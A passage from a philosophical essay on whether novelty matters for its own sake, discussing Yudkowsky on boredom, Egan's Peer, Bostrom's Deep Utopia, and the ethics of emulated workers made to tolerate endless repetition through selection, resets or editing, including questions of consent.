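Other commenters disputed the premise about efficient agents. One argued that boredom, or at least the behaviour that goes with it, is useful for almost any goal, because an agent searching a large space of possibilities does badly if it keeps going back to the same place. On this view, any good optimiser will avoid repeating itself while much of the space is unexplored, and Yudkowsky's machine repeats itself only because he assumes it has nothing left to find. The same commenter argued elsewhere that a gold-mining machine would keep digging but would drop unproductive research, and that a task as big as spreading through the galaxy would take a very long time to explore.

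Another reader of Yudkowsky argued from competition. Animals that seem to suffer from boredom, such as parrots and dogs, tend to live long lives in varied surroundings and have to learn a lot. Spiders and sea urchins don't, and they sit still for hours without apparent distress. If intelligent minds keep competing, they will keep changing each other's surroundings, and those that stop learning will lose. But this reader judged which animals don't mind boredom mainly by how little they move. That is weak evidence, because the caged mink that lay awake and motionless were probably bored.

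Yudkowsky replied to the first commenter in an interview that the choice between exploring and exploiting has a standard solution, and that it leads to a future we would find worthless. In a discussion of "Value is Fragile", he gave evolved aliens a medium chance of having something like human boredom and a paperclip maximiser a low one. The aliens' chance is higher because getting used to things is common in nervous systems, and a species might turn that into something it valued.

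The two sides agree on much of what an efficient agent would do early on, but disagree about what happens when exploring stops being useful. In the two-option example with one choice remaining, an agent that explores only as a means will take the known 5 points, because it can't use anything it learns. An agent that values doing something new at 4 points, on top of any pay, will explore even on its last turn, because the untried option is worth 6 points to it on average, including the 4 for novelty. The two agents could still behave identically for the first 95 turns out of 100.

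An agent may explore only because what it learns could be useful, so its exploring doesn't show that it values novelty for its own sake. To find out, an observer has to see whether the agent still explores when nothing it learns will be of use. Programs with artificial boredom, which are rewarded for learning, would keep looking for something to learn, but only because someone made learning their goal.

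People's behaviour on this test does not much favour Yudkowsky's view. In Geana and colleagues' slot-machine experiment, boredom was associated with choosing the less familiar machine only when students could use what they learned. This suggests that they explored as a means, though the groups were small. Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better because they have less time to benefit from discoveries. That would also make more sense if novelty were a means, since someone who values it for its own sake has no reason to value it less in old age. One commenter in their sixties reported getting bored more easily than before, but that is only one person.

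The optimiser argument still has some merit after we correct the confusion. If the goal is a future that contains variety, it shouldn't matter much whether anyone produced that variety for its own sake. A civilisation that had to keep inventing for a billion years to survive might contain plenty of what Yudkowsky wants. The commenter could be wrong that boredom is the same as efficient search and still be right that the future would stay interesting for a very long time.

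But a civilisation can explore efficiently even if its members rarely experience anything new. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever made, over and over, while unconscious programs look for a better one. The aliens do nothing new until the programs succeed.

### Peer and the table legs

In Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994), software copies of human minds live in simulated worlds. One of them, Peer, is a harder case because he has plenty of variety and no boredom. A review on the science fiction site Reactor describes him as a Copy who "persistently rewrites who he is".

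At one point in the novel, Peer is making table legs on a lathe. He has made well over a hundred thousand, nobody needs them, and he can imagine nothing more satisfying. Before this he was devoted to mathematics, and before that he wrote comic operas. Software he set up to manage his mind gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and each one absorbs him completely while it lasts.

If novelty is only a means to not feeling bored, Peer's life lacks nothing, because he never feels bored. If Yudkowsky is right, making table legs is a waste, at least after the first few hundred, because Peer is repeating a middle-level activity from which he has nothing more to learn. Many readers will feel that something has gone wrong in Peer's life, which is some evidence that people care about more than the absence of boredom.

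But the lack of novelty is only one of several things wrong in the workshop. The legs are useless, and Peer had no reason to take up woodwork. Changing the story helps to separate these problems. Suppose the software had picked mathematics again, and Peer had spent the same years proving new theorems that nobody would read. If that seems much better, then having something to learn matters, because the work would still be random and useless to others. If it seems just as bad, the trouble is probably that the software chooses his interests for him. The mathematics does seem better, though perhaps only because people admire it more than carpentry.

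Peer's variety also comes from a timer, which could take him away from mathematics the day before a breakthrough or leave him at the lathe for another century. Human boredom is a rough guide, but unlike the timer, it responds to what a person is doing. Peer would do better with software that tracked how much he was learning and changed his vocation when he stopped. That would give him most of what Yudkowsky values without the unpleasant feeling, so even if novelty is an end in itself, it doesn't follow that anyone has to be bored.

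Yudkowsky warns that a mind that loses one of its values will not want it back. Peer has one safeguard against this. While he is at the lathe, he has no wish to do anything else, but the software still holds an instruction to change him. If he had deleted that instruction too, he might have made table legs forever. He would have had a reason to keep it if he still cared about variety, but once it was gone he would have had no reason to restore it.

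It is also unclear whether the man at the lathe is still the person who wrote the operas. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) opens with a passage from the novel about where self-transformation ends and death begins. Changing interests while remembering the old ones is less drastic than dying, but Williams's immortal faced the same difficulty. Peer avoids running out of interests only by becoming someone whose interests have little to do with his earlier ones.

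### Feeling bored and living a boring life

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines that superintelligent AI has gone well and that people no longer need to do anything for practical reasons. *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today* describes human nature in this world as "entirely malleable". People could therefore remove the feeling of boredom. Bostrom distinguishes this feeling from objective boringness. A life is objectively boring if it doesn't merit interest, even if the person living it is fascinated. By this standard, Peer's life at his lathe may well be boring, even though he never feels bored.

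The choice between novelty as a means and novelty as an end would be unusually clear in a utopia. Hammerton's (2024) review, *Deep Utopia*, mentions Bostrom's idea that AI-directed brain editing could give people new knowledge and skills without any study. If learning matters only for the knowledge it brings, a clerk studying her town's history should accept the editing, but if she also wants to discover that history herself, she should refuse and keep reading old letters. Bostrom also suggests "artificial purpose", in which AI designs engaging tasks for people who no longer have to do any. Such tasks would keep her occupied, but whether they would make her life objectively interesting depends on what "objectively interesting" means.

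We can't judge an activity's novelty just by whether it would bore a normal person, because advanced mathematics bores most people and breathing bores almost nobody. Yudkowsky's standard, that there is something left to learn, is more promising but too generous, since a clerk could go on learning serial numbers for years. It also gives a strange result for people who forget, such as H.M. He could learn something from the same magazine every day, so his reading would count as new each time, although anyone watching would call it repetition. To avoid this, we would have to judge novelty against the person's whole life and not only what they can remember.

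*Deep Utopia* (2024), a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, notes that Bostrom spends many pages on whether long lives and enormous populations would use up the opportunities to be interesting. A woman might write a fine history of her town, full of discoveries for her, yet be the billionth person to write nearly the same book. Her life seems interesting until we compare it with the rest of the population. It would be odd to say that strangers she never met made her life worse. Repetition across many lives may make a civilisation less interesting without making any of those lives boring.

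According to *Book Review*, an essay on Bostrom's book from the blog Astral Codex Ten, he suggests that people who ran out of art to appreciate could postpone the problem by slightly changing their standards of what is interesting. The essay explains that this might be acceptable if people don't need the art itself to be interesting and want it only to assure themselves that they aren't cheating. But people can't get much assurance from a standard that changes whenever their lives fail to meet it. Yudkowsky's aliens changed their standards in this way and came to be thrilled by a new shade of pixel.

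Some changes of standards aren't cheating, though. A person who learns to tell one Bach performance from another comes to hear differences that were always there and that affect what the music expresses. Peer may be able to tell table legs apart by the grain of the wood, but if that difference affects nothing else, his fascination isn't evidence that the legs are worth it. Many cases, such as stamp collecting, fall in between, and people already disagree about them.

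*Against Against Boredom* uses a similar distinction to conclude that removing boredom would improve how people feel but not how well their lives go, and that it isn't necessary because a world could have enough interesting things in it instead. The discussion also appeals to Chesterton's fence, the rule that nobody should take down a fence before finding out why someone put it up. A defender of removal accepts the rule but says people can remove boredom once they understand it better. Waiting would help people learn what boredom does. It would help less in deciding whether making table legs is a good way for Peer to spend a century, since he could know everything about how boredom works and still not know that.

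## Emulated workers made to bear endless repetition

Peer chose to rewrite his own mind, but an employer who ran software copies of people might rewrite their minds for profit, perhaps starting with whatever made them tire of their work. Nobody can make such copies yet. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and a human brain has more than a million times that volume. Still, a few writers have worked out how an economy of emulations might operate, and in such an economy someone would have both the means and a motive to remove boredom.

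### What Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom expect

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) uses standard economics to predict what would follow if people could make emulations cheaply and markets for their labour were competitive and lightly regulated. A company could make as many copies of a good worker as it could rent hardware to run, so competition would push wages down to near the cost of that hardware. Most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive people, and these copies might work 12 hours of each day as they experienced it.

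"Spurs" would do most of this work. A spur is a copy that starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires by the end of it. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says spurs would last only a few hours. He estimates that they would cut costs to a half or a third, presumably because nobody has to pay for their evenings and sleep, but the company loses what they would have learned from the task. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death.

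*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a more systematic version. A company could save a worker's state regularly and find the moment when she was working best. For each short task, it could start a new copy from that moment and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might increase output several-fold for tasks that take less than an hour. For longer tasks, the company could save a new state once the worker had learned what she needed.

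Shulman mentions boredom with repetitive tasks, along with fatigue and distraction, as a reason people often work below their best. He treats boredom only as a cause of lost output and doesn't discuss whether it might be useful.

*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014), a passage from *Superintelligence*, discusses the feelings of emulated workers but doesn't mention boredom. Bostrom warns readers not to imagine how they would feel in the workers' place, because owners could adjust a worker's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whichever mood got the most work done. People today report being fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but moods that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit emulated workers.

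Bostrom doesn't claim to know which mood would make emulated workers most productive. Cheerful workers might be prone to flights of fancy that employers don't want, so a sullen or anxious focus on avoiding mistakes might be more productive. Or the best state might be joyful eagerness, in which case the workers' lives could be close to paradise. A sullen clerk could still catch every error while bored all day by forms that would not bore an eager one.

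In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss boredom as one of the mechanisms that make a repeated pleasure less enjoyable. They suggest that designers could loosen this limit in digital minds. They are considering how good such a mind's life could be and don't discuss how much work anyone could get out of it, but an employer might want the same change.

| | Kind of claim | What it says about boredom |
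|---|---|---|
| Hanson | A prediction that assumes cheap emulations and competitive markets | Little directly, though he defends breaks and wandering minds |
| Shulman | A prediction about competition, and a warning that it could destroy human values | It lowers productivity, and fresh copies avoid it |
| Bostrom | A warning that nobody knows whether the most productive mood would be pleasant | Nothing |
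| Shulman and Bostrom | A moral argument about digital minds with very good lives | It limits pleasure, and designers could loosen the limit |

None of them recommends making people who can bear endless repetition. Shulman warns that companies under enough pressure would adopt any change that raised output, even if it risked driving workers insane or altering their values. He would select and test the first emulations carefully for benevolence. Bostrom wants someone to have the power to intervene if things go badly, and wants workers to be able to choose death if their lives become worse than not existing.

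### Three ways to get a worker who doesn't tire

The simplest way to get an emulated worker who can bear endless repetition is to copy someone who already likes the work, which doesn't require altering anyone's mind. A person who enjoys checking files gets the engagement she wants, so the work doesn't bore her. Like the painter in Gorman's example, she keeps the capacity for boredom, and she might still notice if the work changed for the worse.

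But an employer can only select for what it has seen. A man who has happily proofread for thirty years hasn't shown that he would be happy to do it for three hundred. The employer also can't tell from output why someone keeps going. A company that copies whoever checks the most files might get someone who loves the work, someone who wants nothing else from life, or someone who is bored and hides it well.

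The second way is to reset the worker, which removes her memory of having done the task and any tiredness or staleness that has built up. She still wants to be engaged and dislikes it when she isn't. Unlike Henry Molaison, she would also lose any skill she had gained.

Whether resets prevent boredom depends on how long each run lasts. The clerk lost her place in the forms after fifteen minutes. If a company ran copies of her for ten minutes each, they might never be bored. If it ran them for an hour, each might be bored for the last 45 minutes, and a thousand runs would contain 750 hours of boredom. No copy would remember more than 45 minutes of it, and none would remain afterward to complain. That may be better than one person being bored for 750 hours, if boredom gets worse as it goes on, but the total is still large.

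The third way is to edit the worker's motivation. An editor could try to remove the unpleasant feeling, the comparison between actual and desired engagement, or the wish to be engaged at all. Or the editor could make every file as absorbing as the first, which would suit an employer best. Removing the wish to be engaged would probably be a mistake even for the employer, because people with auto-activation deficit rarely start anything unprompted. The stimulant experiment suggests that interest can be raised, but the drug in that experiment helped with a task that already paid.

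Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, so he expects people to find only a limited set of useful edits. Shulman suggests finding them by trial and error on many copies, keeping the most productive and deleting the rest. He expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. A company might therefore create thousands of miserable workers before it produced a contented one, and anyone who defends editing as a way to prevent suffering has to count the suffering of those workers.

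### Whether employers would copy the most docile people

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks the workers in *The Age of Em* are far too human. Hanson often reasons that emulations will do something because people do it, but he also says that companies would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. In a review on Econlib, Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. In *Robin's Turing Test*, published on Bet On It, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them.

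*Caplan Debate Status*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes how Caplan checked five random pages of the book and judged 80 percent of their content wrong. Hanson counted 63 percent from Caplan's own list and attributed half of that to Caplan's belief that the workers would be like robots.

Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that people already vary greatly in how hard they work and how submissive they are. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week. Employees in rich countries now accept more open ranking at work than most foragers or farmers would have. We can still understand all these people by comparing them with ourselves. He expects emulated workers to be somewhat more submissive than we are, but still similar enough for us to understand them this way.

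Hanson's reasons for doubting extreme docility come from an exchange with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who predicted that companies would drug and lobotomise emulations until they thought only about the task in front of them. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that human habits of mind evolved because they were useful, so it makes more sense to repair them than to throw them out. Breaks make people more productive, and he says this depends little on how motivated they are. A wandering mind takes time from the task but helps a worker find hidden problems and opportunities. People who look only at their immediate task tend to lose out to colleagues who build relationships.

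In *Play Will Persist*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson makes a similar argument about play. Young animals spend an estimated 2 to 15 percent of their daily energy on it, and it can be dangerous. One observer saw sea lions kill 26 seal pups, 22 of which had been playing just before the attack. Hanson infers that play must bring large benefits to outweigh the energy and danger, and that one of them is discovering new ways of doing things.

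Much the same could be said for boredom, but a copy with an hour left may not gain what a seal with years ahead of it does. In the earlier example, an agent choosing between a known option and an untried one gained from trying the new one only if it had more than four choices left. A spur that ends this afternoon has little time to use anything it discovers while its mind wanders. So Hanson's reply works better for managers and designers with long careers than for the short-lived copies he expects to do most of the work.

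The company, however, could use what a worker discovers when spurred to explore. Suppose a thousand copies face that same pair of options, with four choices each. If none of them tries the unknown option, they earn 20,000 points in total. If one copy tries it first and the rest wait for the result, the expected total is 23,996. The company therefore benefits from exploration, even though the copy that explores gains nothing on average. But the company could order one copy to explore, so this is not a reason to keep workers who get bored.

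Caplan also asks why owners wouldn't use pain. Hanson thinks threats are useful only for the most routine and physical labour, and says they don't drive the world's few hundred most productive people. Caplan responds on Econlib (2016) that research on motivation mostly covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. An owner of emulations would also know quite accurately what each worker could do, so he could threaten her without wasting punishments on her for missing targets she couldn't meet.

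The Soviet bomb is a single case, and the scientists probably found the physics absorbing, so it is hard to say how much of their effort came from fear. But for work like checking files, Caplan's argument is stronger, because Hanson's exception for routine labour nearly covers it. Hanson's best answer would be that few emulations would do such work. In a passage Caplan quotes, Hanson expects automation to make most jobs at least modestly challenging. Ordinary software would then do the endlessly repetitive work, except for dull tasks that still needed human judgement.

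Even if Caplan is right, a docile clerk may be as bored as anyone else and say nothing, and a frightened one may be bored and unable to leave. An employer that selects people who never complain therefore has less reason to ask whether they are bored. It also loses a way of finding out, much as neurologists couldn't tell from the professor's silence.

### What a team of reset copies would miss

An example with invented numbers, not taken from Hanson or Shulman, illustrates the downside of resets. A company starts 1,000 copies of the clerk from the same saved state. Each copy checks 1,000 files and then ends. One file in 2,000 has a fault, the faults are scattered at random, and the copies catch all of them.

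Together they check a million files and find about 500 faults. But each copy finds only half a fault on average, and the chance that a copy finds none is:

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

| Faults the copy finds | Number of copies, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | about 606 |
| One | about 303 |
| Two | about 76 |
| Three or more | about 14 |

Only about 9 percent of the copies see two or more faults. Suppose most of the faults come from one office where somebody misreads a column. A copy needs at least two cases to suspect a pattern, so nine out of ten cannot notice it, and most of the others have just two cases to go on. Every copy did her job perfectly, and the company's output figures would show nothing wrong.

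A single clerk who checked all the files herself, at 1,000 a day, would come across a fault about every second day. After 1,000 working days, or roughly four years, she would probably be able to name the office. She would also have been bored for much of that time and missed some faults, so the copies might still find more.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson raises a related objection to Shulman's plan, arguing that innovation could fall greatly if one central emulation does everything through brief copies. The copies could last longer and specialise, but there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

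Shulman's idea of saving a new state after training partly solves this problem. Once somebody has found out about the office, the company can tell one copy, save her, and start every later copy from there. Hanson expects training to become cheap for this reason. The most serious losses from resetting are therefore in things nobody has discovered yet, because nobody knows to teach them.

### Whether records or a monitor could do the same work

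A shared record would solve the problem with the office. If every copy writes down each fault and where the file came from, the company will have about 500 entries and can count them by office to find the source. This is more reliable than one clerk's memory of four years.

But the record contains only what the copies know to write down. If the company asks just for the number of faults, it learns nothing about their cause. A problem could also involve many files without being a fault in any one of them. Suppose somebody has invented hundreds of families to claim payments, and has filled in every box correctly. A clerk who saw enough of these files, and whose attention drifted from the boxes, might wonder why so many of the families share a birthday. The company could ask each copy to finish by noting anything odd, and somebody could read a thousand notes in an hour or two. That would catch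 some of these problems, but only someone who had seen the same birthday in other files would find it odd.

A separate monitor could also detect when checking was no longer worthwhile. Suppose the office corrects its mistake and the faults stop. A copy who finds nothing in 1,000 files has learned very little, since 61 percent of copies found nothing before. But if the old fault rate still held, the chance of ten copies in a row finding nothing would be about 0.7 percent. After ten such copies, a simple program could therefore alert the company to stop checking, or at least to check fewer files.

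Counting faults is a better way to judge whether the files are still worth checking than relying on the clerk's boredom. She was already bored when one file in 2,000 had a fault, and she would hardly be more bored when none did.

The monitor works because the company has said what it is looking for. Boredom also depends on the worker's own goals, which the company has no reason to monitor. Its monitor might report that the files are no longer worth paying for, but not that the clerk would rather be writing her town history. She could have her own monitor, but she would need the freedom to act on its advice. Boredom at least gives her both the signal and the urge to leave.

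The company also has to decide who does the monitoring. An emulation who reads records all day has a tedious job herself, and if the company resets her, she forgets the trends she is supposed to spot. A plain program doesn't tire, but it counts only what its programmers thought to include.

One copy could instead keep her memories and do the work for years alongside the others. Hanson expects emulations to watch older copies in the same jobs to see what their own futures will be like. If the long-serving clerk grew bored or disgusted, the others would learn something about the job that they couldn't find out in an hour. But she would bear most of the boredom, and the company would have an interest in ignoring what she said.

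According to Shulman, resets can also keep workers' loyalties from drifting, because they regularly replace each worker with a saved copy whose loyalties are known from testing. He says this could help a government uphold a liberal constitution or enforce a treaty, but could also make an appalling dictatorship permanent. Some of that drift would be learning. A clerk who gradually realises that her files help to cheat poor families of their money has a good reason to change her loyalties, and a reset would erase what she had learned.

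### Whether a contented worker has a good life

None of this matters morally for the workers unless they can feel, and Caplan doubts that they can. In an Econlib summary of his views, he says that if emulations are conscious, their lives will be hard if not hellish, but he asks why mere simulations would be conscious. If he is right to doubt it, there is no suffering to prevent, and removing boredom only gets more files checked.

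If the workers can feel, the case for removing their boredom is straightforward. Boredom is unpleasant, there may be a vast number of copies, and an urge to leave is almost useless to a worker who can't. An opponent can answer that the wrong is keeping the workers there, and that employers will feel less pressure to free contented workers. But if nobody is going to free these workers anyway, leaving them bored only makes their captivity more unpleasant.

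Philosophers have three main kinds of answer to what makes a life go well, and how well the contented clerk's life goes depends on which is right. If only pleasure counts, a clerk edited to delight in every file has a very good life. She may even be better off than any human, because her pleasure doesn't fade.

She also does well if what matters is getting what she wants. Shulman and Bostrom note that designers could give a digital mind desires that are absurdly easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. A desire to check one more file is nearly as easy to satisfy. Some philosophers don't count unreasonable desires, and a standard example is a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Wanting to check files seems reasonable when the checks help families get paid, but it is more like wanting to count grass when nobody will ever use the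 files.

On the third kind of view, a good life contains certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account on which the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans made up of many smaller plans. The clerk's work on files would score poorly on that account, however happy the clerk was. In a footnote to the earlier passage, Bostrom accepts that a world of constantly contented workers might still be deeply objectionable, although moral theories disagree about why.

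Williams objects to making people content by hiding things from them. His objection applies to a clerk who doesn't know she has checked files for ten years because her memory is reset, but not to one who remembers all ten years, knows what else she could be doing, and still likes the work. The charge that contentment hides a poor life is therefore stronger against resets than against selection. Whether it applies to editing depends on whether the edited clerk can still understand and care about what she has given up.

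Defenders of contented workers can reply that outsiders often mistake an unfamiliar life for a bad one. Plenty of people love work that would bore their neighbours, and Bostrom's warning about projecting our own feelings applies to critics too. This reply is fair for people who came to love their work in the ordinary way. But if an employer installed the clerk's love of her work, her enthusiasm is much weaker evidence that the work suits her, because she would be enthusiastic about whatever work the employer had picked.

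### Whether a designed worker can consent

The same difficulty affects consent. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether there is something wrong with engineering a new mind's preferences so precisely that it is sure to agree. They are discussing minds that would support human privileges, but the question applies equally to factory work. They compare it with raising children. Parents and schools pass on values all the time, but a proposal to instil particular dispositions by genetic engineering would be more controversial, even if perfectly safe.

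Shulman and Bostrom also cite a principle that two beings with the same functioning and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. An emulation of the clerk is about as close to the clerk as a digital mind could be. If it would be wrong to alter the human clerk's brain so that she gladly agreed to check files forever, it should be wrong to alter her emulation in the same way.

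Two other works raise more specific objections. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that anyone who designs a being with human-like moral status should give it a proper appreciation of its own value. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing such beings to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

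Schwitzgebel and Garza's objection is strong if Caplan's worker is docile because she thinks she doesn't matter. It is weaker for a clerk who values herself, enjoys working with files, and would refuse to work in pain. The objection from autonomy also applies to that clerk if somebody designed her to enjoy the work so that she would serve. It applies less easily to a person who liked the work before anyone scanned her.

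The best reply to both is that no mind chooses its first preferences. Parents, genes and luck shape a human being, and someone who builds a mind from nothing has to give it some desires. Building one that hated its work would hardly be kinder. But an emulation starts with the desires of the person whose brain was scanned, so an editor who makes it love files has to override them.

Consent given beforehand looks more promising. Hanson points out that a person can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. The clerk might agree on Monday that on Tuesday a copy of her will check files for an hour and then end. The copy will remember agreeing. The clerk's consent counts for more than that of someone designed to give it, because nobody has edited her and she was capable of finding the work dull and saying no.

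This still leaves a gap, because the original clerk goes home on Tuesday evening and the copy doesn't. The copy may see the bargain differently once she knows she is the copy. The obvious remedy is to let her stop whenever she likes, without a penalty. The company could run ten copies and see how many asked to stop. But it could also use those trials to look for a saved state from which copies never asked, much as Shulman imagines companies testing copies for loyalty. After enough searching, the absence of requests to stop would show only that the company had found such a state.

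Editing removes even this evidence, because the edited clerk will say yes whether or not the edit was good for her. As a safeguard, the company could keep her unedited state. Once a year it could run the unedited clerk, show her a full record of what the edited clerk had been doing, and ask whether that should continue. She would serve the same purpose as the instruction that moved Peer on from his lathe, except that she could consider the record before deciding.

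A defender of editing might object that the unedited clerk is the wrong person to decide, because she would be judging a life by feelings that the person living it doesn't have. It would be like asking a woman who hates opera whether her friend should renew a season ticket. The comparison has some force, but the friend came to like opera by going to it, while the edited clerk likes files because an employer who profits from them decided that she should. Of the two clerks, only the unedited one can give an answer that the employer didn't choose.
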